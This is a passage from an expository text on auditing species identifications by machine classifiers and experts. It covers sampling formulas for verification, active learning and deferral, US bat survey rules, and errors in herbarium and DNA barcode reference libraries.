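When two checkers disagree, differences in their skill can settle what would otherwise be a tied vote. Suppose a careful birder reports 95% of the birds present and makes false reports 0.1% of the time, while a less careful one has rates of 70% and 1%. If only the careful birder reports a species, the probability that it is present is 85%. If only the less careful one reports it, the probability is 7%.

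The model estimates the birders' reliability and the contents of the clips together, without known correct answers. If a birder often misses species that others report, the model assigns them a lower detection rate and gives less weight to their answer when they report nothing. Because the data were so sparse, Wang and colleagues also had to build in expectations about how good birders usually are.

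On AUC, the ranking measure from the tree fern study, majority voting scored 0.849 and the four versions of the model scored between 0.881 and 0.905. The most elaborate version, which allowed for species that occur together and for birders who know some species better than others, scored lowest of the four. There were too few annotations to estimate all its parameters well.

A single experienced ornithologist provided the reference labels for this comparison by annotating the 115 clips that the simplest version classified with the least certainty. The scores therefore apply to hard clips and, as in the BirdNET test, depend on one person's hearing.

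Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know the truth. In one set, the simulated annotators knew some species better than others, and Wang and colleagues varied the average number of annotations per clip:

| Annotations per clip | AUC, majority vote | AUC, model allowing for differences between species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.837 |
| 1.6 | 0.861 | 0.906 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.959 |
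| 4.0 | 0.969 | 0.989 |

The model helped at every level, but adding annotations helped more. A simple vote with 1.6 annotations per clip beat the model with 0.8. The formula multiplies the birders' probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent given the correct answer. If they all learned the same wrong name for a species, the model would assign a high probability to their shared mistake.

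### When only one expert is left

With only one expert, there is no disagreement from which to estimate errors. Suppose several people answer a yes-or-no question about one species, and their errors are independent. The researcher doesn't know how common the species is or each person's two error rates, but can observe how often each pattern of answers occurs, such as yes-yes-no.

| People | Independent frequencies observed | Unknowns |
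|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

When n people answer the same yes-or-no questions, their combined answers provide 2ⁿ − 1 independent frequencies for estimating 2n + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates per person and the share of cases where the true answer is yes. At least three people are therefore needed to estimate everyone's error rates without an outside standard or strong assumptions. A classifier can be one of the three if its errors are independent of the others'. In Hungary, fewer than a quarter of animal species have three or more national experts.

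If the only available expert confirms 73% of a classifier's reports, as in the earlier Redwing audit, and nobody knows how accurate the expert is, several values for the classifier's precision are possible. It could be 73% if the expert never errs, 80% if the expert has the error rates in the earlier example, or 70% if the expert accepts every real Redwing and one in ten of the other birds. Checking more clips would reduce the uncertainty around the 73% but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A model like Wang and colleagues' would still produce an estimate, but it would depend heavily on what the researchers had assumed about the expert.

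A lone expert can still test their own consistency by re-identifying old specimens with the labels hidden. Culverhouse and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch a good deal of random error, but it can't catch a mistake the expert makes every time. In the bumblebee experiment, 27% of all decisions were wrong in all three rounds, and a retest would have counted them all as consistent.

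## How many machine identifications to check, and which ones

A programme with a reliable checker still needs to decide which identifications that person should check. In verification sampling, it selects a few by a stated rule and uses the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

### A simple random sample

The simplest rule gives every identification the same chance of selection. If an expert checks n identifications and finds that a share p are right, the standard error of the estimate is:

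standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. A programme that expects its classifier to be right 95% of the time, and wants to confirm this to within two percentage points, therefore needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

The size of the archive doesn't appear in the formula, so 456 checks are enough for 100,000 identifications or for 100 million. Fewer are enough only when the archive is small. For 1,000 identifications, the number is about 313, because the sample covers a good part of the archive.

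Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, so a margin of one percentage point needs about 1,825 checks and half a point needs about 7,300. The calculation also relies on a guess about the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier is right only 80% of the time, 456 checks will give a margin of 3.7 points instead of two.

The expert must also check items from all over the archive. Camera traps often take bursts of pictures of the same animal, and a classifier tends to get a whole burst right or wrong. If an expert checks entire bursts of m pictures, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a burst, the checks are worth only:

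effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 46 bursts of ten pictures and a correlation of 0.5 within each burst, checking all 460 pictures gives about as much information as checking 84 independent ones. All these formulas assume that the expert is always right, so the auditor still has to correct for the expert's mistakes.

The standard error is no use when the expert finds no errors at all, because it is then zero, as if the classifier were certainly perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the error rate e could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a sample without errors:

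(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3 / n

If an expert checks 300 identifications and finds no errors, the programme can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If the expert finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

### Rare species and missed detections

A random sample contains mostly common species. A species that makes up one record in 10,000 has only a 4.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 456. An expert would have to check about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one record would be little evidence of how accurately the classifier identifies it. This is why iNaturalist still couldn't judge accuracy for its rare groups after validators had assessed 22,000 observations.

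The programme can avoid this problem by sampling each reported species separately. If a classifier reports a rare frog in 100 clips out of a million, an expert can listen to all 100. If 60 of them contain the frog, the classifier's precision for that species is 60%.

However, the expert can't learn from those checks how many frogs the classifier missed. If the expert also listens to 300 random clips from the other 999,900 and hears no frogs, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the 999,900, or almost 10,000 clips, could still contain one. The classifier's recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%. To show that it finds at least half of the frogs, the expert would have to listen to about 50,000 unreported clips and hear no frogs in any of them.

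### Sampling by score

When a classifier misses a call, the clip's score is often just below the threshold. An expert can therefore find missed calls faster by checking more of the higher-scoring clips below the threshold, but the programme then needs to correct for this uneven sampling when it calculates the result.

Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, describe a way to do this without choosing a threshold. They estimate call density, the share of clips that contain a species' call. The researchers sort all the clips by score and divide them into four bins: the lowest-scoring 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and the top 12.5%. An expert then checks 50 random clips from each bin. Here is an invented example with 100,000 clips:

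| Bin | Clips | Checked | Contain the call | Estimated clips with the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 50,000 | 50 | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Next 25% | 25,000 | 50 | 1 (2%) | 500 |
| Next 12.5% | 12,500 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 2,500 |
| Top 12.5% | 12,500 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 200 | 51 | 13,000 |

To get the overall density, the researchers weight the result from each bin by the bin's share of all clips:

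density = 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.13

Without the weights, the answer would be 51 out of 200, or 25.5%, which is almost twice as high.

The standard error also combines the bins. If W is a bin's share of all clips, p the share of its checked clips that contain the call, and n the number checked:

standard error = √(sum over bins of W² · p(1 − p) / n)

In the example, this gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 clips would have a margin of 4.7 points, and matching the binned sample's margin would take about 900 random checks.

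The same 200 checks also give an estimate of recall. If the programme reported only clips in the top bin, it would report about 10,000 of the 13,000 clips with the call, a recall of 77%.

The estimate is weakest in the lowest bin, where the expert found no calls. That bin adds nothing to the standard error, but by the rule of three, up to about 6% of its clips could contain the call, which would add 2,900 clips and lower the recall to 63%. Navine and colleagues avoid a standard error of zero by adding 0.1 to both the number of clips with the call and the number without it in each bin, then describing the uncertainty with a beta distribution. This puts the expected share of clips with the call in the lowest bin at 0.2%, or about 100 clips. They chose 0.1 because their 90% intervals then contained the true density about 90% of the time in simulations, even for uncommon species.

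That choice works if the classifier gives low scores mostly to clips without the species. It could fail badly for a type of call the classifier never learned, because many of those calls would end up in the largest bin, where 50 checks cover the smallest share of clips.

The researchers tried the method on 17.5 hours of recordings from Hawai'i in which people had annotated the birds. For the Hawai'i 'amakihi, a common honeycreeper, 200 checks gave a density of 33.3%, compared with 38.0% in the annotations. For the 'ōma'o, a thrush, the method gave 20.0% and the annotations 15.5%. The 90% interval included the annotated value for the 'amakihi but narrowly excluded it for the 'ōma'o. The annotations may also contain errors, for example where a call fell across the boundary between two clips.

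The 'ua'u, an endangered petrel, called in only 0.9% of clips, so the team checked 200 clips per bin instead of 50. The estimate matched the annotated density, and every confirmed call came from the top bin. For a rarer species, a programme could keep splitting the top bin. With ten bins, the top one would contain one in every 512 clips. If a species called in one clip out of 10,000 and all its calls scored highly enough, it would be in about 5% of the clips in that bin, and 50 checks would find two or three. In simulations of more common species, using more than four to six bins didn't improve the estimate further, but checking more clips per bin kept reducing the error.

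One set of checks may not work for every site. Navine and colleagues tried to save work by applying the results from the whole study to the scores at each site. At three sites where annotators had found no 'amakihi, this method estimated that the bird was in 12%, 21% and 26% of clips. Another method correctly gave zero at those sites, but it put the 'ua'u, a petrel, in 97% of the clips from Mauna Kea, where the annotated figure was 19%. The team thinks the classifier had learned to associate the petrel with the wind on the quiet mountaintops where it nests. Checking each site separately avoids assuming that one set of checks works for all of them, but 200 checks at each of five sites comes to 1,000 for a single species.

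### Checks for a model that expects mistakes

Ecologists often want to know how active each species is at each site, and mistaking one species for another can distort these estimates even when a classifier is fairly accurate. For example, a site's recordings might contain 900 calls from a common bat and 100 from a rare one. A classifier that labels 10% of the common bat's calls as the rare bat and gets 90% of the rare bat's calls right will label 90 + 90 = 180 calls as the rare bat, making it seem almost twice as active as it is.

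An ecologist can build these mistakes into the statistical model. Let ψₖ be the share of calls that come from species k, and θₖⱼ the probability that the classifier labels a call from species k as species j. The probabilities of the two kinds of data are:

checked call, truly species k and labelled j: ψₖ · θₖⱼ

unchecked call labelled j: sum over all k of ψₖ · θₖⱼ

The checked calls show how often the classifier confuses each pair of species, and the model uses these error rates to interpret the far more numerous unchecked calls.

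In *Leveraging an observed-data likelihood improves the use of machine learning labels* (*Annals of Applied Statistics*, December 2025), Oram, Banner and colleagues studied how many calls to check and how to choose them. They simulated acoustic surveys based on real data and compared several ways of randomly selecting calls for experts, as well as two ways of fitting the model. The default method repeatedly fills in the species of each unchecked call with a random guess. Oram and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of all the possible species, as in the second expression. With smaller sets of checked calls, their method ran faster and had less estimation error. A programme may therefore get better estimates from the same expert checks by changing only how it fits the model.

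The right number of checks also depends on the species. Stratton, Irvine and colleagues (2022) found that bat species that are hard to detect and often misidentified needed more checking (*Coupling validation effort with in situ bioacoustic data improves estimating relative activity*). ValidationExplorer, a software package for planning acoustic surveys, lets ecologists simulate their own survey with different numbers of identifications checked and different rules for choosing which ones to check. The simulations show how wide the resulting intervals would be and how often the intervals would contain the true value. They require assumptions about how common the species are and how often the classifier confuses them, so a new programme may have to check a small random sample first.

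### One expert budget for training and testing

The people who check a classifier's answers are often the same people who label its training data. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies, express this as a division of the expert budget B, the total number of labels or hours a programme can afford:

B = B_train + B_val

B_train is the part of the budget for labels used to improve the model, and B_val is the part for labels used to measure how good it is. Most of the reviewed research concerns B_train.

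Active learning is a way of choosing which clips or pictures an expert should label for training. The model processes a large unlabelled pool, and software selects the items that seem most useful, often those the model classifies with the least confidence. The expert labels these, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. Labelling 100 difficult pictures is meant to improve the model more than labelling 100 random ones, most of which it would have classified correctly anyway.

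Labels collected through active learning give misleading estimates of a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier names 10,000 pictures. It gives high confidence scores to 9,000 of them and gets 99% of those right, and it gives low scores to the other 1,000 and gets 59% right. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If active learning selects 500 of the low-scoring pictures, the expert will find that only about 59% of the classifier's answers were right. Thresholds and calibration curves based on these 500 pictures would also be wrong for the other 9,500. Testing the retrained model on the same 500 pictures would overstate its accuracy, because it has been trained on those labels.

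Weights can sometimes correct the bias, as they do for score bins, but only if every picture had a known chance of selection. Many active learning methods take only the items at the top of a ranking, so pictures classified with high confidence have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence. McEwen and colleagues recommend setting aside a separate, representative sample for testing and including it in the budget. They also recommend recording how people selected each training label, because archives last longer than models and labels chosen to suit one model may be less useful for training another.

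Active testing applies a similar idea to B_val. Software chooses which of the classifier's answers an expert should check so that the programme can estimate its accuracy as precisely as possible. It picks likely errors more often, but it knows the probability qᵢ of picking item i at each draw and uses this to correct the result. If N is the number of items, n the number of checks, and eᵢ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

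estimated error rate = (1/n) · sum over checked items of eᵢ / (N · qᵢ)

An item that is three times as likely as average to be picked therefore counts for one third as much.

For the 10,000 pictures, an expert could estimate overall accuracy to within two percentage points by checking a random sample of about 119 pictures the software was confident about and 66 it was unsure about, which is 185 checks instead of 456. The saving depends on predicting well where the errors are. If the software selects a confident answer for checking at only a tenth of the average rate and that answer is wrong, the error counts ten times. In a sample of 200, it alone raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

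A stopping rule can save more work by letting the expert finish once the confidence interval is narrow enough. The interval must remain valid even if the expert looks at it after every check. With the ordinary formula, an expert who finds no errors in the first 20 checks would get an interval of zero width and stop. This would happen 36% of the time with a classifier that is 95% accurate, and the programme would conclude that the classifier never makes mistakes.

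Developers also need to decide when to stop training. Many of the studies in the review continued until they had used up their labels or completed a fixed number of cycles. McEwen and colleagues prefer, in principle, to stop when the model reaches a target performance, but someone has to label a separate set of data to measure that. A rule that needs less labelling is to stop when the model's error on its training data falls to a fixed fraction of its starting value, but this doesn't show how well the model works on new data.

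The review gives no formula for dividing labels between measuring accuracy and training, and lists this as a problem for future research. A programme could start with the precision it needs. With 1,000 labels, it could use 456 to measure overall accuracy to within two percentage points and the other 544 for training. Measuring accuracy separately for each of ten species with the same precision would take 4,560 labels, more than the programme has. Margins of five points would take about 730 and leave 270 for training. These figures assume that the classifier is about 95% accurate for each species and that experts can find enough examples of each.

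### How much active learning really saves

Seven studies in the review reported how many fewer labels active learning needed than random selection. The average reduction was 64% and the largest was 89%. Some other studies claim reductions of more than 99%.

McEwen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the reported benefits of active learning. Large camera-trap collections contain many nearly identical pictures, so a small random sample might also have been enough to train the model. Studies that don't compare active learning with random selection can't rule this out. The comparison also needs repeating, because the reported performance of random selection has varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings. Active learning sometimes does no better than random selection, or does worse. In one comparison of seven methods on long environmental recordings, margin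 sampling, which selects items whose two most likely labels have similar scores, never beat random selection. The largest gains came from methods that selected uncertain items that also differed from each other.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take an already labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal them only for the items the software selects. The simulated expert always answers immediately and never says "I can't tell". Real experts often take longest to identify the items that are hard for the model, and they can't identify some of them at all. Of the review's 66 studies of particular animal or plant groups, only 20 reported use in an actual monitoring project. None were about bats, although bats are among the animals that people monitor most intensively by sound.

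The studies also almost never count the labels needed for testing. If active learning reduces the number of training labels from 1,000 to 360, the saving is 64%. Adding 456 test labels to both totals gives 1,456 and 816, a saving of 44%. If each actively chosen label also takes twice as long as a random one, the saving in expert time is only 19%. The 44% and 19% figures are invented examples, but they show why a programme may cut its training labels by a large percentage and its specialists' time by a much smaller one.

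### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

Many programmes want to use a finished classifier and have experts handle only the difficult cases. In deferral, the programme accepts the classifier's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person.

*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) tests this on diatoms, microscopic algae used to assess water quality. The dataset had 35,447 pictures of 759 taxa from French regional atlases. The team trained a classifier on 25,522 pictures, used 2,835 to adjust its confidence and choose a threshold, and tested it on the remaining 7,090.

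The original model was overconfident. The researchers corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output zₖ for each taxon by a number T before converting the outputs into probabilities:

probability of taxon k = exp(zₖ / T) / sum over all taxa j of exp(zⱼ / T)

The best value of T was 2.12. In a simplified example with two taxa whose raw outputs differ by 4, the original model would be 98% confident in its answer and the adjusted model 87%. The ranking of the taxa doesn't change, so the model gives the same answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11.7 to 5.5 percentage points.

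With a threshold of 0.934, the classifier handled 66.2% of the test pictures by itself and left the other 33.8% to an expert. The macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of all taxa so that a rare taxon counts as much as a common one, was 90.35% for all test pictures and 99.01% for the ones the classifier handled.

N'gadi and colleagues conclude that deferral could reduce specialists' workload by two thirds. That holds if every picture takes the same time, but the deferred pictures include small specimens and side views that even experienced people find hard to identify. If a deferred picture takes three times as long as an easy one, the saving is about 40%. The share of deferred pictures could also differ in a real river. The classifier deferred every test picture of some taxa that were rare in the atlas collection, and the researchers point out that these taxa aren't necessarily rare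 in nature. Where one of them is common, the expert would have many more pictures to check.

Deferral can't catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If a classifier accepted 66.2% of 100,000 pictures and got 1% of those wrong, it would produce 662 wrong names that no expert would see. The researchers chose the threshold with a simple method, although an available algorithm would have given a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Even that guarantee would apply only to new pictures that resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

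Species missing from the training data are a particular problem because the classifier's probabilities have to add up to 100% across the taxa it was trained on. If a new species looks unlike any of those taxa, the probability may be spread over several of them, and the picture will go to an expert. If it closely resembles a species in the training data, the classifier may name that species with high confidence. The second case is more worrying because newly arrived or undescribed species often resemble known ones.

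The diatom study could have provided some evidence about this, because some taxa had so few pictures that they ended up in the test set but not the training set. However, the researchers don't report separately how often the classifier deferred these taxa.

A programme that uses deferral therefore still needs an expert to check a random sample of the accepted answers. The sample shows how often accepted answers are wrong, and it may also reveal a species unfamiliar to the classifier if that species is common enough. A species that makes up 0.5% of the accepted pictures has a 78% chance of appearing among 300 checks, but one that makes up 0.01% has only a 3% chance. Mixing in test pictures of unfamiliar species can show whether the classifier defers them, but only for the species someone thought to include.

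### When American bat surveys call for a person

The United States has a rule of this kind for bats. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) explain how developers can use sound recorders to survey a site for the Indiana bat, the northern long-eared bat and the tricolored bat before clearing trees. The guidelines are voluntary, but the agency might not rely on a survey that departs from them unless it has approved the departure.

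Surveyors run approved software on all the recordings and look at the results for each site and night. The software also calculates a p-value for each species, which is low when misidentification of other bats is unlikely to explain all the recordings assigned to that species.

| Software's result for one site and night | What the surveyors do |
|---|---|
| No recordings of a target species | No further analysis |
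| At least one recording, p-value of 0.05 or less | Accept that the species is present, or have a person review the recordings |
| At least one recording, p-value above 0.05 | Assume that the species is present, or have a person review the recordings |

A single recording is therefore enough for surveyors to consider manual review, but they can instead accept the software's result and discuss the next steps with the agency.

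The p-value can be misleading for rare bats. If the software mistakes 2% of little brown bat calls for Indiana bat calls, 500 little brown bat calls will produce about ten false Indiana bat identifications. Adding three real Indiana bat calls would hardly change the p-value. *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species* (Hopp, Solick and colleagues) found that two programs did poorly at determining whether a species was present when it made up a small share of the recordings. Under the 2026 guidelines, a high p-value can't rule out a species by itself.

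Software can also report bats that probably aren't there. Roby and Jordan (2024) surveyed 12 sites in eastern North Carolina with nets and sound recorders. People had caught the southeastern myotis in the area before, but never the endangered northern long-eared bat. The researchers caught the southeastern myotis at six sites, but the software indicated that the northern long-eared bat was probably present.

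Anyone who reviews the recordings must have several years of experience and submit a résumé. For two of the three approved programs the guidelines discuss, the reviewer starts with the recordings the software assigned to the target species. If none of these is convincing, the reviewer goes through the other recordings in the relevant frequency range, including those the software couldn't identify. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service prefers reviewers to accept the software's identification unless they can clearly explain why the call couldn't belong to the target species.

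This review can correct false reports and may turn up calls that the software missed on the same night. But it covers only nights when the software assigned at least one recording to a target species. In parts of the west, where other bats have similar calls, surveyors should run a second program if the first finds no northern long-eared or tricolored bats. The second program helps only if it identifies calls that the first one missed.

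A negative survey normally remains valid for at least five years, so a developer has nothing to gain from paying an expert to look for bats that the survey missed. Paying an expert to review a reported bat may benefit the developer, because repeating the survey can't overturn a positive result.

Surveys cover more than one night, which reduces the risk. If a bat calls on four nights and the software has an independent 20% chance of missing it each night, the chance of missing it on all four is only 0.16%. But if the software consistently mistakes the local bats for another species, more nights won't help. To find out how often this happens, the agency could collect recordings from many surveys and have experts review a random sample of the nights when the software didn't report the target species.

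## Reference collections as a standard to check against

An expert who checks a classifier's answers can also be wrong, and nobody can find the mistake later unless someone has kept the evidence. A reference collection is a set of identified specimens, recordings, images or DNA sequences that people compare new material with. It holds the organism or recording itself as well as the name somebody gave it.

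In 1938 the collector J. Louis pressed an African plant and identified it only as a member of the ginger family. Another botanist named it *Aframomum alboviolaceum* in 1945. A third decided in 1976 that it fitted no known species of *Aframomum*, and in 2014 two specialists recognised it as a new species, *Aframomum lutarium*. Goodwin, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections*, traced these changes from the slips attached to the specimen. If the collection had kept only a list of names, the plant would still be listed as *A. alboviolaceum*, because nobody could have re-examined it.

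### Types, vouchers, barcodes and recordings

A type specimen fixes the meaning of a species name. If botanists disagree about which plants the name covers, they examine the type. A voucher specimen supports a single record or DNA sequence. *What ‘unexplored’ means* describes vouchers as evidence that an organism existed at a particular place and time.

The largest DNA barcode library is the Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD), which shares many records with GenBank, a public archive of all kinds of DNA sequences. Expert-labelled images and recordings, such as those in a classifier's test set, are references too. Each kind of reference can expose different errors:

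| Reference | Classifier errors it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type specimen | A name that the classifier learned for the wrong species | Whether a particular photograph shows that species |
| Voucher specimen | A wrong label on a photograph, recording or sequence of that same organism | Errors on organisms that nobody kept |
| DNA barcode library | Confusion between look-alikes, including females and larvae that identification keys leave out | Species that share a barcode, or that the library lacks or misnames |
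| Labelled images and recordings | Confusion between known species, and changes from one version of the classifier to the next | Characters that the camera or microphone didn't capture |

### Wrong names in plant collections

Collections need experts too, because a misnamed specimen keeps its wrong name until an expert on the group examines it. Goodwin and colleagues compared the earlier names on about 4,500 *Aframomum* specimens, from 40 herbaria (collections of dried plants) in 21 countries, with the names in a new monograph of the genus. At least 58% of the earlier names had been wrong.

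"Wrong" names here include the name of another species, a genus or family name alone, and a synonym, meaning a superseded name for the right species. Software with an up-to-date list can replace a synonym with the current name, and a genus-only name such as "*Aframomum* sp." is incomplete rather than false. So fewer than 58% of the specimens had been mistaken for another species.

The team also looked at dipterocarps, a family of tropical trees. Botanists often divide one collection into duplicates and send them to several herbaria. Of 9,222 dipterocarp collections split this way, 29.1% had duplicates under different names. At least one of those names must be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Duplicates with matching names may still share a mistake. For *Ipomoea*, the morning glories, 40% of the 560 names in the GBIF database were synonyms and another 16% were invalid, erroneous or unrecognised.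 These are percentages of names, so they don't show how many specimens were affected.

Goodwin and colleagues conclude that more than half of tropical plant specimens probably have the wrong name, a large extrapolation from three groups. A botanist writing for the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh would have guessed about 20% before the study and now believes the figure is well over half, though not in every group. The blog iPhylo (2015) accepted that museum labels have considerable problems but complained that the team hadn't published its data.

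The names on *Aframomum* specimens improved in jumps, each time a specialist worked through the genus. In between, specimens accumulated faster than anyone could name them, and the number of tropical plant specimens in herbaria doubled between 1970 and 2000. A revision also doesn't automatically correct the labels. Many herbaria still used conflicting names for dipterocarps, even though the group had recently been revised.

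Revisions can also change which categories a classifier should have. *The discovery of the Amazonian tree flora* (ter Steege, Vaessen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a new treatment of the tree genus *Guatteria* merged 62 species into 15 others. Twenty-six of them went into *Guatteria punctata*. A classifier trained on the old labels would have 27 categories for this one species.

### Wrong names in DNA libraries

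Estimates of how often DNA libraries are wrong range from under 1% to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Leray, Knowlton and colleagues (2019), in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*, grouped similar sequences and looked for labels that clashed with the rest of the group. They estimated that between 0.44% and 2.56% of barcodes from insects and other arthropods had the wrong genus. That estimate excludes sequences with the right genus but the wrong species, and any mistake shared by all the records in a group.

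Tests with newly collected insects give much worse results. Vihavainen, Kiljunen and colleagues (2025), in *Megabarcoding dark taxa*, sequenced 9,120 Finnish scuttle flies and checked 843 of them by anatomy. BOLD had named only 68% of these correctly. The researchers re-examined the problematic reference specimens and corrected their names, and BOLD then named 100% correctly. This retest used the same flies that had revealed the errors, so it doesn't predict perfect results for new ones, but it shows that most of the problem was in the names, not the DNA. The corrected library also let the team identify females of the genus *Phora*, for which no key exists, by matching their barcodes to those of males.

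In *Questionable Species Names for Distinct Species Clusters*, Yakimenko, Romanovich and Lukhtanov (2025) sequenced DNA barcodes from butterflies in the Ulyanovsk region of Russia. The barcodes formed 76 distinct groups, and the BOLD reference library gave a single correct species name for 35 of them. The other 41 (54%) were problematic. Misidentified records in BOLD accounted for 56% of the problems, similar barcodes in different species for 22%, unresolved taxonomy for 18% and gaps in the library for only 2%.

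A problematic result isn't necessarily a wrong one. The dingy skipper, a small brown butterfly, matched nine correctly named records from Western Europe and one labelled as a clouded yellow. Most users would ignore the odd one out. A low error rate among records can therefore produce many confusing searches. If a share e of records is wrong, the errors are independent, and a search returns k matches, then:

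P(at least one wrong name) = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

With 2% of records wrong and 25 matches, the most that the butterfly team's searches returned, this is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

Auditors can also blame a library for their own mistakes. Meiklejohn, Damaso and Robertson (2019), in *Assessment of BOLD and GenBank*, sequenced 17 insects from the Smithsonian's collection at the FBI Laboratory. BOLD identified six correctly and GenBank nine. Pentinsaari, Ratnasingham and colleagues (2020), in *BOLD and GenBank revisited*, re-examined the same 17. For seven of them, the FBI team had given BOLD the sequence of the wrong DNA strand. Four sequences came from a different animal than the one being tested. One labelled as a dragonfly's, for example, came from a gall midge, probably one tangled in the dragonfly's legs. Excluding those four, each library identified nine of the remaining 13 correctly.

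In the remaining four cases, the museum's own identification was in doubt. A cricket labelled *Gryllus assimilis* came from Virginia, well outside that species' known range, so the name from the libraries was probably better. Two members of the second team had created BOLD and had an interest in defending it, but other people can check most of the team's explanation because the Smithsonian kept specimens, labels and loan records. The flea is an exception, because the laboratory had used it up and the second team could only examine others from the same vial.

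Names in a library can also be less independent than they look, since ten records that agree may all depend on one person's identification. Buckley, Dopheide and colleagues (2026), in *Prospects for Complete DNA Barcode Coverage of the New Zealand Insect Fauna*, found 49,661 New Zealand insect barcodes in BOLD. Software had named most of the specimens, usually only to family, and most records with a species name didn't state how the specimen was identified. Stein and Gailing (2025), in *Identification of BOLD engine deficiencies and suggestions for improvement*, examined 808 records of *Tachina* flies and found public records whose species names came entirely from other barcodes.

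Many species have no barcode to compare with. Buckley and colleagues found barcodes for only 18% of New Zealand's described insect species. The figure was 59% for introduced species and 12% for native ones. An auditor using barcodes is therefore more likely to catch a classifier's mistake about an introduced insect than about a native one.

### How a lizard's old name reaches a search result

Mulcahy, Ibáñez and colleagues (2022), in *DNA barcoding of the National Museum of Natural History reptile tissue holdings*, found DNA sequences from five Mexican lizards labelled *Holbrookia maculata* in the BOLD and GenBank databases. None belongs to that species as taxonomists now define it. Three came from Mazatlán, where collectors found the original *Holbrookia elegans*, and their DNA groups with that species.

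Mulcahy and colleagues think the museum's identifications followed an older taxonomy. The error would then have spread like this:

1. A museum catalogued the lizards as *H. maculata* under the older definition.
2. Taxonomists changed the definition, but the catalogue kept the old name.
3. Researchers sequenced the specimens and published the barcodes under the museum's name.
4. Anyone who sequences a similar lizard from Mazatlán may now get *H. maculata* as the closest match.
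5. If that person uploads the new sequence under the same name, the next search will find more records that agree.

If someone also photographed the new lizard and used the barcode result as its label, an image classifier could learn the mistake too.

The Smithsonian, like many museums, tells borrowers to verify the names of specimens, but some don't. The name on a published sequence is hard to correct because often only the person who submitted the sequence can change it. In one study of anole lizards, researchers submitted 52 sequences to GenBank as *Anolis tropidonotus* and then assigned 48 of them to other species in their paper, but never updated the GenBank records.

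A voucher at least lets someone re-examine the animal. Buckner, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The critical importance of vouchers in genomics*, looked at 1,300 vertebrate genomes that serve as references for their species in GenBank. Only 11% had a voucher listed, ranging from 3% for mammals to 15% for birds. Some of the other animals may be in museums, but without a link from the genome, a user would have no easy way to find them.

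Researchers bought several electric eels from an aquarium dealer, sequenced the genome and kept no specimens. Taxonomists later split the electric eel into three species that live in different regions and differ in appearance. A preserved eel from the same batch, or a reliable record of where the dealer got the eels, might have shown which species the genome belongs to.

A voucher doesn't guarantee a good barcode. *Construction of a COI DNA barcode reference library for non-volant terrestrial mammals* links barcodes for 48 kinds of Taiwanese mammal to museum specimens or archived tissue that others can re-examine. It warns that a laboratory may accidentally sequence a copy of the barcode gene from the cell nucleus, which can give a misleading result even if the animal was identified correctly.

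### Fewer new specimens

Forbes, Young and Thrall (2025), in *Global sampling decline erodes science potential of natural history collections*, analysed about 160 million specimen records in GBIF, grouped by the year in which people collected the specimens. Collections are still growing, but they are adding specimens more slowly:

| Group | Peak, specimens a year | Recent average, specimens a year | Fall | Forecast fall in 2033 data |
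|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates and their closest relatives | 389,900 (1964–68) | 206,588 (2010–19) | 47% | 46% |
| Plants | 1,161,296 (1980–84) | 661,760 (2010–19) | 43% | 35% |
| Insects and other arthropods | 924,910 (2008–12) | 672,344 (2015–19) | 27% | 28% |

Museums can take years to enter a specimen in a database, so counts for recent years are always too low at first. To account for this, Forbes and colleagues used copies of GBIF from 2007 to 2023 to measure how the count for each collecting year grew as late records arrived, and then projected that growth forward. Most of the decline remained after this adjustment. The insect figures are the least certain because museums have large backlogs of unsorted insects. Comparing any year with a peak also makes the decline look as large as possible.

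Collectors are also covering fewer species and less ground each year, although collecting has increased in some places, including Brazil and South Korea. Rohwer, Rohwer and Dillman had already warned about the slowdown in *Declining growth of natural history collections fails future generations* (2022). In the Amazon, ter Steege and colleagues counted about 10,400 tree specimens collected per year after 1960, but about 2,600 per year in the last five years of their data, which ended in 2015.

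Forbes and colleagues suggest that the decline in collecting may be due to tighter budgets, stricter permits and a growing belief that photographs and recordings make specimens less necessary, but they didn't test these causes. If that belief is reducing collecting, the growth of photo records is weakening one of the best ways to check them. Less collecting also means less training material for classifiers and, as with the loss of staff, fewer people who learn to collect and identify specimens. Researchers who return to a neglected place later can't collect the specimens they would have found there in 2015.

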